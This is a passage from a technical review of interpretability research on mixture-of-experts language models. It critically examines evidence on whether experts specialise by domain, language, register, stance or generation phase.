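On sentences written for other experts, the router left a given expert idle in 80% of cases. Herbst and colleagues count this as evidence of selectivity, but OLMoE uses only 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so an average expert is idle on 87.5% of tokens anyway. The evidence for selectivity therefore comes from the sentences written to match the expert.

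In their analysis of vocabulary clusters, the words that late-layer experts promoted diverged from the layer's average far more when the vocabulary was divided into 5,000 clusters than when it was divided into 10. They take this as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks. However, splitting a cluster into smaller ones can raise the measured divergence but never lower it, so finer divisions would tend to show more divergence whatever the experts did. The low divergence for broad clusters is better evidence for their conclusion than the gap between the broad and fine results.

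### Experts described by the features they produce

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, avoid choosing categories in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of a mixture-of-experts layer and asked which experts produced each feature it found. Because the layer's output is a weighted sum, the strength $f$ of an active feature divides exactly among the selected experts:

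$$f = v \cdot y + b = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,\bigl(v \cdot E_i(x)\bigr) + b$$

Here $v$ is the direction that the autoencoder uses to detect the feature and $b$ is a constant. If three experts contribute 6, 3 and −1, the method ignores the negative value and assigns them shares of 67%, 33% and 0%. An expert "dominates" a feature if its share, averaged over a corpus and normalised across experts, is at least 20%.

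The researchers analysed layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million features per layer and 1.5 billion tokens of text. Between 57 and 62% of features had exactly one dominant expert, and 85 to 93% had one or two. In layer 30, the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied 51% of its strength on average, while the highest router weight averaged 23%. Ranking the contributions separately for every feature would produce some of this concentration even if no expert had lasting preferences. The figures for dominant experts are more convincing because they average each expert's share over the corpus.

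GPT-5.5 then described up to 2,000 features for each expert in layer 30 and judged whether the descriptions fitted a theme. For four experts, the results were:

| Expert | Theme | Share of its features | Share among other experts' features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

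These experts have narrower themes than "code" or "mathematics", but they are unusually coherent examples. Expert 72, by contrast, combines algorithms with exercise and health, which no single subject would cover. The earlier confound also remains with narrower themes, because "Java import statements", one of expert 50's features, describes a subject, a format and texts that contain the word "import".

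GPT-5.5 sorted the labels of the layer's 128 experts into 11 groups. The largest were computing (28 experts), text form (21), and mathematics and reasoning (20). Text form covers punctuation, delimiters, document structure and encoding errors. Together with the groups for language and for entities and identifiers, it accounts for 36 experts, so sorting by subject alone would misdescribe 28% of the layer.

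The same language model described the features, named the experts and grouped them, so its biases may have influenced the categories. The labels also cover only one layer of one model. But the method explains why routing logs can make experts look less specialized than they are. The router can select an expert for many ordinary words, while the expert's distinctive contribution comes from a few particular contexts. For example, the main words for expert 72, weighted by router score, were "the", "and" and "of", but one of the features it dominates responds only to the comparison operator in a binary search.

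### Domain neurons inside mixed experts

An expert that runs on several domains may still process them differently. Zhou and colleagues tested this by calculating how much two domains' neuron sets would overlap if each expert ranked its neurons in the same order for both, so that the sets differed only in how many neurons came from each expert. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the calculated overlap was 29%, but the observed overlap was 16%. The experts that the two domains share must therefore rank their neurons differently for each domain.

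A domain's exclusive neurons were concentrated in some experts rather than spread evenly over all of them. On average, the experts with a disproportionate number of these neurons made up 13 to 23% of a layer's experts but held 66 to 83% of the neurons. Across all experts, those with a higher concentration tended to be selected more often in that domain, with median correlations of 0.37 to 0.67 depending on the model.

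Part of this correlation is built into the score, since an expert's neurons gain importance every time the expert runs. Dividing the score by the number of tokens the expert processed lowers the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.38, though it remains positive in every model. Routing therefore gives only a partial view of how a model divides up domains.

Their pruning experiment suggests that these neurons matter for performance. They removed half of the routed neurons from Qwen3-30B-A3B, keeping those most important on a chosen collection of texts. When the collection covered 11 groups of texts in both formats, the model scored 4.0 on MBPP, a set of Python problems. When it covered only five kinds of free-form generation, the model scored 66.8. With the broader collection, they had evidently removed neurons that mattered for writing code and kept neurons for other material, including multiple-choice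 questions. The test changed both subject and format, so it doesn't show which made the difference.

### The same experts in every domain

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Illusion of Specialization*, arguing that a small "standing committee" of experts receives much of the router weight in every domain, even in models that already have shared experts. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, into nine domains and ran the questions through OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each domain, they ranked the experts in a layer by average router weight. The committee consists of the experts that were in the top $k$ in more than 80% of domains and had the best combinations of high and stable rank.

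The lists were very similar, with an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.87 in all three models. In OLMoE, this means that two domains shared about 7.5 of their top 8 experts. The committees in the nine representative layers had two to five members. They held 61 to 71% of the total router weight in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 51 to 67% in Qwen3 and 30 to 44% in OLMoE. The paper's claim that committees consistently hold a majority is therefore wrong for OLMoE.

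These figures generally describe routing only at the last token of each prompt, where the researchers recorded it by default. If multiple-choice prompts all end with the same words, the router receives similar hidden states there whatever the subject. The OLMoE figures suggest that something like this happened. The Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly the experts share the weight, was 0.90, close to the 0.875 expected if every prompt used the same eight experts with equal weight. Three of the 64 experts held 44% of the weight, compared with about 5% under even use. Such concentration is hard to reconcile with training that spreads tokens over all the experts.

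The committee may therefore reflect the end of a multiple-choice question more than the model's processing in general. Wang, Xu and colleagues present supplementary results on C4, a corpus of web text. Measuring the committee's share at every position in ordinary text would test the broader claim more directly.

In another analysis, they looked at individual words. "Which", "what", "suppose", "the" and "in" repeatedly activated committee members across at least three domains, while chemical symbols and financial terms were spread over many experts. The researchers infer that the committee controls reasoning and syntax, and that the other experts supply knowledge. A simpler explanation is that common words occur in every domain and tend to go to the same experts in each. This would also explain why domains shared more neurons when Zhou and colleagues considered only common tokens.

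Committee membership also depends on how many experts run. When the researchers lowered OLMoE's $k$ from 8 to 6, 39% of the original members remained in the committee, and at $k = 4$, 17% did. When they raised $k$ to 12 or 16, fewer than 30% remained. A fixed core of general-purpose experts should change less than this.

Suppressing committee members in layers 2, 10 and 26 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced its MMLU accuracy from 39% to 12%, 9% and 3% respectively, and the model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with suppressing other experts. In layer 26, only about 5% of the answers that the model did give were correct, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The intervention may have disrupted how the model selects or writes an answer letter. In that case, the experts would matter for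 the answer format, but the result wouldn't show that they do general reasoning.

### When studies disagree because they measure different things

Shared experts and specialized experts can coexist in the same layer. In an invented example, legal texts always use experts 1 to 8, while biology texts always use experts 1 to 3 and 9 to 13. Experts 1 to 3 form a committee that fills three of the eight places (37.5%) in both domains. A classifier can still identify the domain perfectly from the five experts that each domain uses alone. A study of committees and a study of routing signatures could therefore both be right about this layer, but each would describe only part of it.

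The sequence of experts a token passes through can contain information that no single expert provides. Suppose a model has two layers with two experts each. Half of the legal tokens go to expert 1 in both layers, and the other half go to expert 2 in both. Half of the biology tokens go to expert 1 and then expert 2, and the other half go to expert 2 and then expert 1. Every expert then runs equally often on both subjects, so none looks specialized, but the path always identifies the subject. Ye and colleagues' claim that paths are more coherent than individual experts is therefore compatible with weak preferences at each layer.

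Studies of single experts also measure different stages of the computation. Lasy and colleagues looked for features that predict when the router selects an expert and found them scattered over many themes. Herbst and colleagues found clearer roles when they looked at the texts where an expert's output was largest, as did Zhuo and colleagues when they looked at the features an expert helped to produce. An expert that receives a mixture of tokens but contributes strongly to only some of them would fit all three results.

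Conclusions about training also depend on whether researchers measure experts or neurons. *OpenMoE* reported that experts' preferences appeared early and then barely changed. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that the ranking of OLMoE's experts by importance was very stable between successive pre-training checkpoints, with a median correlation of 0.99. For neurons the median was 0.94, and the changes accumulated until the correlation between the first and last checkpoints was only 0.34. What experts do with the tokens they receive can therefore change substantially even when routing stays stable.

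Other disagreements depend more on which texts were compared. Jiang and colleagues and Avinash both counted how often experts ran, but Jiang and colleagues found almost no difference in Mixtral's routing between three kinds of academic text, while Avinash found large differences in OLMoE's routing between four kinds of task. Mixtral's 8 experts per layer, compared with OLMoE's 64, may be too few to show finer distinctions. But academic texts also resemble one another in style, whereas a Python function and a story share little vocabulary or formatting. Running the academic texts through OLMoE would show how much of the disagreement comes from the model rather than the texts.

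## Language, dialect, register and stance

Translation changes nearly all of a passage's words but keeps its meaning, whereas the word-sense experiments keep a word and change its meaning. A router that followed only content would use the same experts for a passage and its translation, while one that followed only vocabulary would use largely different ones. Routers in trained models follow both content and vocabulary to some extent, at different depths.

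### One passage in many languages

Bandarkar and colleagues ran the FLORES passages through Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. For each passage and layer, they compared the average router shares of the English version, $q_{\text{en}}$, with those of the translation, $q_{\text{tr}}$. Their entropy adjustment divides the Jensen–Shannon divergence by an upper limit that depends on how concentrated the two distributions are:

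$$D = \frac{\mathrm{JSD}(q_{\text{en}}, q_{\text{tr}})}{\log_2 N - \frac{1}{2}\bigl(H(q_{\text{en}}) + H(q_{\text{tr}})\bigr)}$$

The limit holds because the divergence equals the entropy of the averaged distribution minus the average of the two entropies, and no distribution over $N$ experts has an entropy above $\log_2 N$. The divergence also can't exceed 1 bit, so the score has a lower maximum where routing is concentrated. With 128 experts and an average entropy of 5 bits, the denominator is 7 − 5 = 2, and the score can't exceed 0.5. Entropy falls with depth in these models, so the adjustment makes high scores harder to reach in late layers than in early ones.

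In Qwen3, divergence from English followed a U-shape for all 12 languages, high in the first layers, low in the middle and high again at the end. The late rise is more convincing than the early fall because the adjustment works against it. The pattern had exceptions in the other models. In gpt-oss-20b, the first layers diverged more than the last. Phi-3.5-MoE fitted the pattern only without its first two layers, because its first layer sent every language to the same few experts, which the researchers couldn't explain. OLMoE, trained almost entirely on English, had a clear U-shape only for French and Chinese, which it handles reasonably well.

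High divergence at the start fits the strong influence of word identity there. Routing may separate again at the end because the model has to produce a word in the right language. The low divergence in between means that a passage and its translation used experts in similar proportions. These averages can't show that individual words and their translations went to the same experts, but the multilingual groups that Ye and colleagues found among expert paths are more direct evidence that they did.

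The models routed a language more like English when they performed better in it. Bandarkar and colleagues measured performance with Belebele, a reading test with questions about the same FLORES passages. In OLMoE's middle layers, the correlation between a language's routing divergence from English and its Belebele accuracy was between −0.95 and −0.80. In gpt-oss-20b it was weaker, between −0.60 and −0.40. With 12 languages, a correlation must have a magnitude of about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, so most of the gpt-oss-20b values would not be significant on their own. Routing for Bambara, a West African language on which the models scored close to guessing, stayed far from routing for English at every depth.

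Similarity between languages explained only a small part of this relationship, and the pattern held but was slightly weaker with French or Chinese as the reference. The amount of training data could still explain both variables. A model trained on a lot of French has had more opportunity to learn the language and to connect it with what it learned in English.

When the researchers compared medical instructions and mathematics problems with the English FLORES passages, routing diverged most in the middle layers, the opposite of the pattern for languages. These differences were smaller than those between languages, and the comparison wasn't matched, since instructions and word problems differ from encyclopaedic passages in format as well as subject. Still, the results suggest that changing the language affects routing most in the early and late layers, while changing the subject or task affects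 it most in the middle.

The models also routed non-English text to a narrower range of experts. Routing entropy fell faster with depth than for English, and two tokens from the same passage shared more experts, especially in the last layers. Bandarkar and colleagues infer that the models have fewer experts for other languages than for English. Tokenization may contribute, because tokenizers often break text in poorly supported languages into short fragments that recur many times in a passage. Two random tokens are then more likely to be identical, and identical tokens tend to share experts.

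The researchers also looked for experts that ran at least 30 percentage points more often on another language than on English, and for experts that ran at least 30 points more often on mathematics or medicine than on general English text. No expert in any of the four models was in both groups. The researchers describe this as strong evidence that the models separate language from task skills. But so few experts pass the threshold that chance alone might explain the lack of overlap. In the middle 16 layers of gpt-oss-20b, only 9 of 512 experts qualified as mathematics experts. If 20 of the 512 were language experts, nine experts chosen at random would include 0.35 of them on average. The opposite layer profiles are better evidence of separation than the lack of overlap.

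### Experts that favour one language

*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* examines how individual experts divide ten languages in Qwen3-30B-A3B. It starts with the 15 experts that run most often for each language in a layer. If expert $i$ runs on a fraction $p_i^{(a)}$ of the tokens in language $a$, that language's share of the expert is

$$W_i^{(a)} = \frac{p_i^{(a)}}{\sum_b p_i^{(b)}}$$

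An expert is "language-exclusive" if one language's share exceeds 0.4, and "shared" otherwise. Despite its name, a language-exclusive expert can also process other languages. For example, an expert that ran on 20% of Swahili tokens and 3% of tokens in each of the other nine languages would count as exclusive, because Swahili's share would be 20/47, or 0.43.

The early and late layers had many exclusive experts and the middle layers had few, which matches the divergence curves. Differences between languages are less clear. High-resource languages such as French and German had few exclusive experts. According to the main text, English and Chinese, the dominant languages in training, had the most, but according to the appendix, Bengali and Swahili did.

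The choice of languages also affects the number of exclusive experts. An expert that ran on 20% of the tokens in French, Spanish and German, and on 1% in each of the other seven languages, would count as shared, because none of the three has a share above 0.30. French and Spanish can therefore have fewer exclusive experts because they are related, whereas Bengali and Swahili have no close relatives in the sample. The researchers interpret the small number for high-resource languages as a sign that these languages use shared experts well. Comparing only Arabic, Korean, Bengali and Swahili would test this better, because no two of them are closely related.

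Masking a language's exclusive experts gives clearer results. The researchers prevented the router from selecting these experts in five early, five middle or five late layers, then gave the model school mathematics problems in that language. They scored whether each answer was correct and whether it was in the right language.

| Layers masked | Bengali: correct | Bengali: right language | French: correct | French: right language |
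|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 97.6 | 86.4 | 88.0 |
| Early | 53.6 | 99.2 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| Middle | 84.0 | 98.0 | 86.4 | 88.4 |
| Late | 72.4 | 24.8 | 88.0 | 3.6 |

After late masking, the model solved the French problems as well as before but almost never answered consistently in French. The same thing happened in translation, and even when the model only had to repeat a text in its original language. After early masking, the model kept answering in Bengali but misread the problems. Swahili accuracy fell from 54.8 to 6.8. Masking another language's exclusive experts changed little, so removing experts doesn't by itself explain the damage.

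For French, the late experts therefore control the form of the answer almost independently of its content. The separation is less clean for Bengali, where masking the late experts also lowered accuracy by 12 points. The weak effect in the middle layers is harder to interpret, because those layers have few exclusive experts to mask. It fits the view that languages share experts there, but it doesn't show what removing equally many experts at each depth would do.

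Both studies also tried to improve performance in other languages by making their routing more like English routing. Bandarkar and colleagues raised the scores of the experts that English mathematics problems used most in the middle layers. Average accuracy on the same kind of problem in ten other languages rose from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3, from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9% to 71.5% in gpt-oss-20b. English accuracy fell slightly in all three, so the change didn't simply make the models better at mathematics. Results varied widely by language, from a gain of 9.6 points for Swahili in gpt-oss-20b to a loss of 4.4 for Thai in Qwen3. Including layers just outside the middle range lowered performance.

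In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, steering towards the shared experts used by English raised average accuracy in six languages from 80.8% to 82.7% at the best steering strength. These gains support the idea that poor access to the right middle-layer experts limits performance in other languages. But the gains are small, and the researchers in both studies tuned the intervention to each model.

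### From language to dialect and register

Language is only a partial stand-in for style. Translating a formal English letter into French replaces almost all of its vocabulary but keeps much the same register, while a chatty English rewrite changes the register and keeps most of the nouns. Translation could therefore affect routing much more than a change of register would, or affect it in different layers.

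Models' competence also varies much more between languages than between registers. A model that reads Bambara badly may route it differently because it fails to recover the meaning, which changes the content available to the router. Current chat models understand both formal and chatty English, so a similar failure is unlikely. The language of an answer also restricts almost every word the model can produce, while a formal answer can use most of the same words as a chatty one. Late-layer experts that keep an answer in French may therefore have no counterparts that keep it formal.

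Both multilingual studies compare scripts of the same language, but neither compares dialects. Bandarkar and colleagues found that routing in the middle layers was much more similar between Arabic in Arabic script and Arabic in Latin letters than between unrelated languages such as Bengali and French. The two Arabic versions have the same content but share hardly any tokens. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* reports similar routing for simplified and traditional Chinese in the last layer, but the many characters they share could explain this.

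A dialect usually changes fewer tokens than a new script does, so its effect in the middle layers might be smaller still. But dialect can suggest who is writing, and a model may respond to that. Testing this would require the same statements in two dialects of one language, comparing only the words that both versions share. Without such a test, the results for scripts are only a rough guide to the effect of dialect.

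Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) provide the closest evidence on register in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*. They fine-tuned OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral on requests that came with a system message, an instruction placed before the conversation. It described the preferred style of the answer, such as formal or casual, as well as the reader's background knowledge, the level of detail and what would count as harmless. They first trained only the routers, then the experts that the retrained routers selected most often.

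They then compared the original and fine-tuned models in one layer each, choosing a layer where fine-tuning had changed the routing strongly. Their tool was a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes the hidden states of two models with one shared set of features. Each feature $j$ has one vector, $d_j$, for reconstructing each model's states, and the lengths of these vectors indicate which model it belongs to:

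$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{original}}\rVert}{\max\bigl(\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{original}}\rVert\bigr)} + 1\right)$$

The value is 0.5 if both vectors are equally long and 1 if only the fine-tuned model uses the feature. In each model, 111 to 157 features scored at least 0.9, out of 65,536 in OLMoE and Qwen3 and 131,072 in Mixtral. In OLMoE, 52% of these features concerned style. The most common theme in Qwen3 (45%) and Mixtral (40%) was the reader's background knowledge.

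Most of these features in OLMoE (85%) and Qwen3 (82%) were active mainly on the instruction in the system message, not on the answer. A feature that responds to "write formally" is following the content of a request about style and may not respond to formal prose itself. Only Mixtral had a large share, 41%, that responded mainly to the answer.

The strongest feature in Qwen3 responded to words such as "audience", "expert" and "advanced". Expert 101 in layer 25 received 52% of the tokens on which this feature was active, while an average expert in that model receives 6.25% of tokens. The expert could be following a description of the reader or just that group of words.

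Islam and colleagues used a language model to describe the features and tested whether the descriptions predicted where each feature was active. The average F1 scores were 0.65 for OLMoE, 0.63 for Qwen3 and 0.70 for Mixtral, compared with 0.67 for labelling every example as active. The descriptions were reliable only for the strongest activations, where they scored 0.81 to 0.88.

To link features to experts, the researchers compared how often each expert ran on tokens where a feature was active with how often it ran on other tokens in the same texts. In Qwen3 they kept one expert per feature in each layer. The links scored 0.94 for distinctiveness, where 1 means that no two features share an expert, but assigning each feature one of 128 experts at random would score about 0.99. The links' stability is more informative, because the researchers tended to find the same expert again when they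 resampled the texts, with a score of 0.81. The links are therefore unlikely to be random, but this doesn't establish that each preference has its own route.

An intervention showed that the linked experts matter to what fine-tuning changed. When the researchers raised these experts' logits in the original model by two standard deviations, its predictions moved closer to the fine-tuned model's than when they raised the logits of randomly chosen experts. This doesn't show that the experts carry register, because the fine-tuned model also differed in other ways and the researchers had trained its routers on this task. Islam and colleagues describe the expert sets as correlational.

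A more direct test would separate the requested register from the written one. A researcher could request a formal or a casual answer to the same question, then use teacher forcing to run the model on both answers after each request. If an expert follows the request, the router should select it at a different rate on the same casual answer when the request changes. If it follows casual wording, the router should select it more often on the casual answer under both requests. The introspective register needs the same test, since the effects of a request for reflection and a reflective answer are easy to confuse.

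### Harmful requests and refusals

Studies of safety behaviour often compare harmful prompts with benign ones, which differ mainly in content. "How do I forge a signature?" and "How do I bake rye bread?" differ in topic and vocabulary before the model takes a position on either, so an expert that runs more on harmful prompts may be responding to crime as a subject. Adding "How do banks detect a forged signature?" as a benign prompt would help control for topic. The two forgery questions would still differ in purpose, which is also part of their content.

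A comparison between a forgery request and a request about bread is harder to interpret if the routing log includes the answers. A model will usually refuse the first and answer the second, so the topic of the prompt and the stance of the answer change together. An expert used more for the forgery request can then look like a safety expert, even if the router only separates fraud from baking.

To study stance, researchers need to compare a refusing and a complying answer to the same prompt, as *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) and *RARE* (Zhang and colleagues) do. The shared prompt can't cause a difference in routing between the two answers. But the answers differ in wording as well as stance, since refusals use stock phrases and complying answers contain much more of the topic's vocabulary.

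This design rules out the prompt's topic as an explanation, but the answers can still differ in topic. One solution is to use refusals that discuss the subject at length, such as by explaining how forged signatures harm their victims. Another is to include refusals of harmless requests. An expert that follows stance should run more on refusals in all these cases, even on words that also appear in the complying answers.

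### The same question with and without a document

The same paper contains a better-matched comparison, in which the measured words stay the same. Fayyaz and colleagues looked for experts that affect whether a model relies on a supplied document or on its own memory. This is a question of stance towards a source, since the answer can follow the document or contradict it. In one example, the document falsely states that Google developed the iPod, so the answer to "Who is the developer of iPod?" that is faithful to the document is "Google".

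One experiment used two versions of each prompt, built from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. One version contained the passage followed by the question, and the other contained only the question. The experiment recorded expert selections only on the question's tokens, so the measured text was identical in both versions.

Let $A^{(1)}_{\ell,i}$ be the number of question tokens on which expert $i$ in layer $\ell$ runs when the document is present, and $N^{(1)}$ the total number of question tokens in that condition. The superscript 2 marks the condition without the document. The score is the difference between the two selection frequencies, which the paper calls the risk difference:

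$$\Delta_{\ell,i} = \frac{A^{(1)}_{\ell,i}}{N^{(1)}} - \frac{A^{(2)}_{\ell,i}}{N^{(2)}}$$

An expert that runs on 18% of question tokens with the document and 6% without it scores 0.12. The score is positive if the expert runs more often with the document and negative if it runs less often.

These pairs don't vary stance directly. The document also introduces the topic, provides the answer and moves the question later in the text. An expert with a positive score could be responding to any of these changes, so the steering experiment has to show whether the experts affect how the model uses the document.

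For steering, Fayyaz and colleagues replace the router's logits with the logarithms of its softmax shares, $s_i = \log p_i$, which puts different models on a common scale. They then move a chosen expert just above the highest score or just below the lowest:

$$s_i \leftarrow \max_j s_j + \varepsilon \quad \text{(activate)}, \qquad s_i \leftarrow \min_j s_j - \varepsilon \quad \text{(deactivate)}$$

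In the four-expert example from the beginning, the scores are −0.49, −1.49, −1.99 and −3.49. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, activating expert 4 raises its score to −0.48. Experts 1 and 4 then run, each with about half the weight. Deactivating expert 1 instead makes experts 2 and 3 run, with weights of 0.62 and 0.38. Activation is therefore the more forceful change, because it gives the expert a large weight on every token, even tokens it doesn't suit.

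To make models more faithful, the researchers mostly deactivated experts that ran more often without the document. They deactivated 500 of Qwen3's 6,144 experts and 50 of OLMoE's 1,024. In gpt-oss-120b, which has 4,608 experts, they deactivated 100 and activated 5.

The tests covered several ways a document can conflict with a model's usual answer. In the counterfactual tests, including CF-TriviaQA and MQuAKE, the document contained an altered fact. In the unanswerable test the document lacked the answer, and in the inconsistent test several documents contradicted each other, so a faithful model had to point this out. MCTest, an ordinary reading test, served as a control. The table gives the percentage of faithful answers (correct answers for MCTest) before and after steering.

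| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | gpt-oss-120b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithEval, inconsistent | 28 → 45 | 74 → 88 | 40 → 45 |
| FaithEval, unanswerable | 47 → 59 | 37 → 43 | 26 → 38 |
| FaithEval, counterfactual | 52 → 57 | 35 → 42 | 68 → 70 |
| CF-TriviaQA | 81 → 85 | 52 → 64 | 82 → 82 |
| MQuAKE | 81 → 97 | 83 → 97 | 97 → 94 |
| MCTest (control) | 95 → 95 | 95 → 98 | 84 → 83 |

Faithfulness rose in 13 of the 15 comparisons, while the control scores changed little. The gains on unanswerable and inconsistent questions are especially useful evidence, because the model had to detect that the documents didn't support an answer and couldn't just copy one from the text.

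How the researchers ranked the experts made a large difference. On MQuAKE, when they ranked experts by risk difference, deactivating the top 100 raised Qwen3's faithfulness from 81% to 86%. Deactivating 200 raised it to 93%, and 500 or 1,000 raised it to 97%. When they ranked experts by log-odds ratio, the corresponding results were 84%, 84%, 82% and 78%. Like other ratios, the log-odds ratio gives high ranks to experts that rarely run in one of the conditions.

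The log-odds result also suggests that removing an arbitrary group of experts doesn't make Qwen3 more faithful. The comparison isn't fully matched, because removing rarely used experts disrupts the model less. A stricter test would deactivate experts that are used as often overall, but equally often in both conditions.

The experts linked to use of the document were concentrated in the middle layers, where Bandarkar and colleagues also found the largest differences between subjects and the smallest between languages. It remains unclear what those experts follow, because the same question was tested only with a relevant document before it and with no document. Putting an irrelevant document of the same length before the question would keep the position and format the same but remove the useful evidence. Any experts that still ran more often than with no document would be responding to the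 presence of a document rather than its relevance.

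## Routing on the prompt and routing during generation

Fayyaz and colleagues logged routing while the model processed the question, but judged faithfulness by the answer it wrote afterwards. During prefill, the model processes text that someone else wrote, whereas during generation each token it produces becomes part of its input. The hidden states that the router receives then depend on the wording, plan and stance the model has already adopted, as well as on the prompt.

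The router works the same way on the prompt and during generation. Its weights don't change, and attention uses only earlier tokens. So if a researcher feeds a finished answer back to the model by teacher forcing, each token should get the same experts as before, apart from rounding effects. Differences in routing between the two phases come from the text's words, its position after the prompt, and the template markers that show whose turn it is.

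### Similar prompts, different answers

Wang and colleagues, who showed that similar hidden states get similar experts, also tested whether a prompt's routing predicts the routing of the answer. They gave Ling-mini, an instruction-tuned model, three kinds of paired prompts: questions about different concepts in the same style, questions about one concept in plain or mathematical language, and requests for solutions to competition problems in different languages. They measured the cosine similarity of expert frequencies, first on the prompts and then over longer and longer stretches of the answers.

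Routing similarity on the prompts was nearly perfect for all three pairs. During generation, it stayed high for some pairs and fell sharply for others, and routing on the prompts did not predict which pairs would diverge.

The high similarity on the prompts may come partly from the design, because the comparison includes the tokens before the first difference. If two 40-token prompts, including the template, share their first 34 tokens, at least 85% of their expert selections match regardless of what the remaining words mean. Comparing only the tokens after the first difference would test more fairly whether the router already distinguishes the requests. The warning still matters for research on style, because a request for mathematical language may add only two words to the prompt but change every sentence of the answer.

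### One question, sixty writers

Wang and colleagues also compared solutions by 60 models to 30 questions from the February 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. Because experts in different models don't correspond to each other, they compared how each of three mixture-of-experts models routes texts by different writers. For each text, they took the smallest set of experts that together received 80% of the selections, then measured the Jaccard similarity between pairs of these sets.

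Solutions to the same question by different writers overlapped by about 60%, and so did solutions to different questions by the same writer. Two attempts by the same writer at the same question overlapped considerably more. This pattern held at every layer.

The figure of 60% is hard to interpret by itself. Two sets of 40 experts with a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 share 30 experts, or three quarters of each set. The chance level also depends on how many experts it takes to reach 80% of the selections. If each set contains a fraction $m$ of the layer's experts, two random sets have an expected similarity of about

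$$J \approx \frac{m}{2-m}$$

The overlap expected by chance is 33% when each set contains half the experts and 60% when it contains three quarters, so an overlap of 60% could be well above chance or no higher than it. Comparing conditions is more informative because they all use the same measure.

Changing the writer thus affected routing about as much as changing the question did. The writer's effect may reflect style, but writers also differ in their methods, their mistakes and sometimes their final answers. The questions all come from one mathematics competition and share much of their vocabulary, so the result doesn't show that changing the writer matters as much as changing the subject from mathematics to law. Rewriting one solution in the style of several models, with every step unchanged, would isolate style better.

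### Prompts that look alike in deep layers

In the third experiment, unrelated prompts could activate nearly the same experts. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a 411-token question from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, had almost the same expert frequencies as a 2,500-token passage about the history of Wimbledon. As the model generated its answer, the two sets of frequencies became less similar.

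To test how general this was, Wang and colleagues kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last layers, choosing those used most on a single handwritten paragraph. On prompts about four topics, doing this in the last two layers raised the prediction loss by less than 10%. The loss rose substantially when the text included a completion, whether or not gpt-oss-20b had written it, so the removed experts evidently mattered for generated text. But percentage increases depend on the starting loss, which is often lower for a model's own output. An increase of 0.1 is 5% of a loss of 2 but 33% of a loss of 0.3, so absolute increases would make a better comparison.

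The chat template explains part of the convergence, since removing it made the prompts' routing less alike. The researchers suggest that the deepest layers are preparing the start of the output. In gpt-oss, this start is almost the same for every prompt, with a marker for the reasoning channel and then a phrase such as "We need to". ERNIE-4.5, an instruction-tuned model that doesn't reason before answering, showed no comparable convergence. Repeating the input up to 12 times produced convergence in models that otherwise lacked it. Repetition strengthens the direction that the hidden states share, but it also lets the model predict text by copying, so unrelated passages then require the same operation.

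Despite these results, routing in the deep layers can still depend on context. In the same model, the word "apple" went to largely the same experts in everyday and coding contexts in the first layer, but the overlap was smaller in later layers. Expert frequencies averaged over a whole prompt can be similar even when individual words go to different experts.

### When the prompt does predict the answer

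In *ELDR*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2026) found a much closer link between routing on the prompt and routing during generation. Their system runs a model on several machines and uses each prompt's routing to group requests that are likely to need the same experts during generation. A machine that handles similar requests loads fewer experts at each step.

One study tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma-4-26B-A4B on a collection of benchmark questions about code, mathematics, medicine and law, and on a collection of real conversations in many languages. For each of 1,000 requests per model and collection, it computed the correlation, across all experts in all layers, between how often each expert was selected on the prompt and how often it was selected during generation. The average correlation was 0.69, ranging from 0.56 to 0.79 across the six combinations of model and collection.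 When prompts were paired with the outputs of other requests, the average was 0.18.

The choice of prompts could explain why this differs from the Ling-mini result. A Python question and a legal question are very different prompts, and each answer usually stays in the domain and language of its question. The prompts in each Ling-mini pair were nearly the same, so differences in their routing could predict little about differences during generation. Choi and colleagues drew the mismatched pairs from the whole collection, so many pairs probably crossed domains. Mismatching requests only within one domain would show how much the prompt predicts beyond its domain.

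A correlation of 0.69 means that experts used often on a prompt tend to be used often in its answer, whereas cosine similarity compares the routing of two different prompts. Both results can hold for the same model, because routing on a prompt may predict the broad pattern of routing in its answer without indicating whether two similar requests will lead to different answers.

### Experts for "Wait"

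Reasoning models write out long reasoning before their answers, which makes generation harder to infer from the prompt. In *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, an early version of *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) looked for experts in DeepSeek-R1 that handle particular kinds of reasoning. They recorded 100 steps of the model's attempts to tune a crystal reactor in DiscoveryWorld, a simulated environment for scientific problem-solving. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 28,672 features on 200,000 token activations taken just before the router in layer 7.

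Experts 133 and 136 were each among the five most frequent experts for eight of the ten tokens listed for the "Wait" feature. The list includes "output" and "3", which express no uncertainty. The top five experts for "Wait" and lower-case "wait" had only expert 133 in common.

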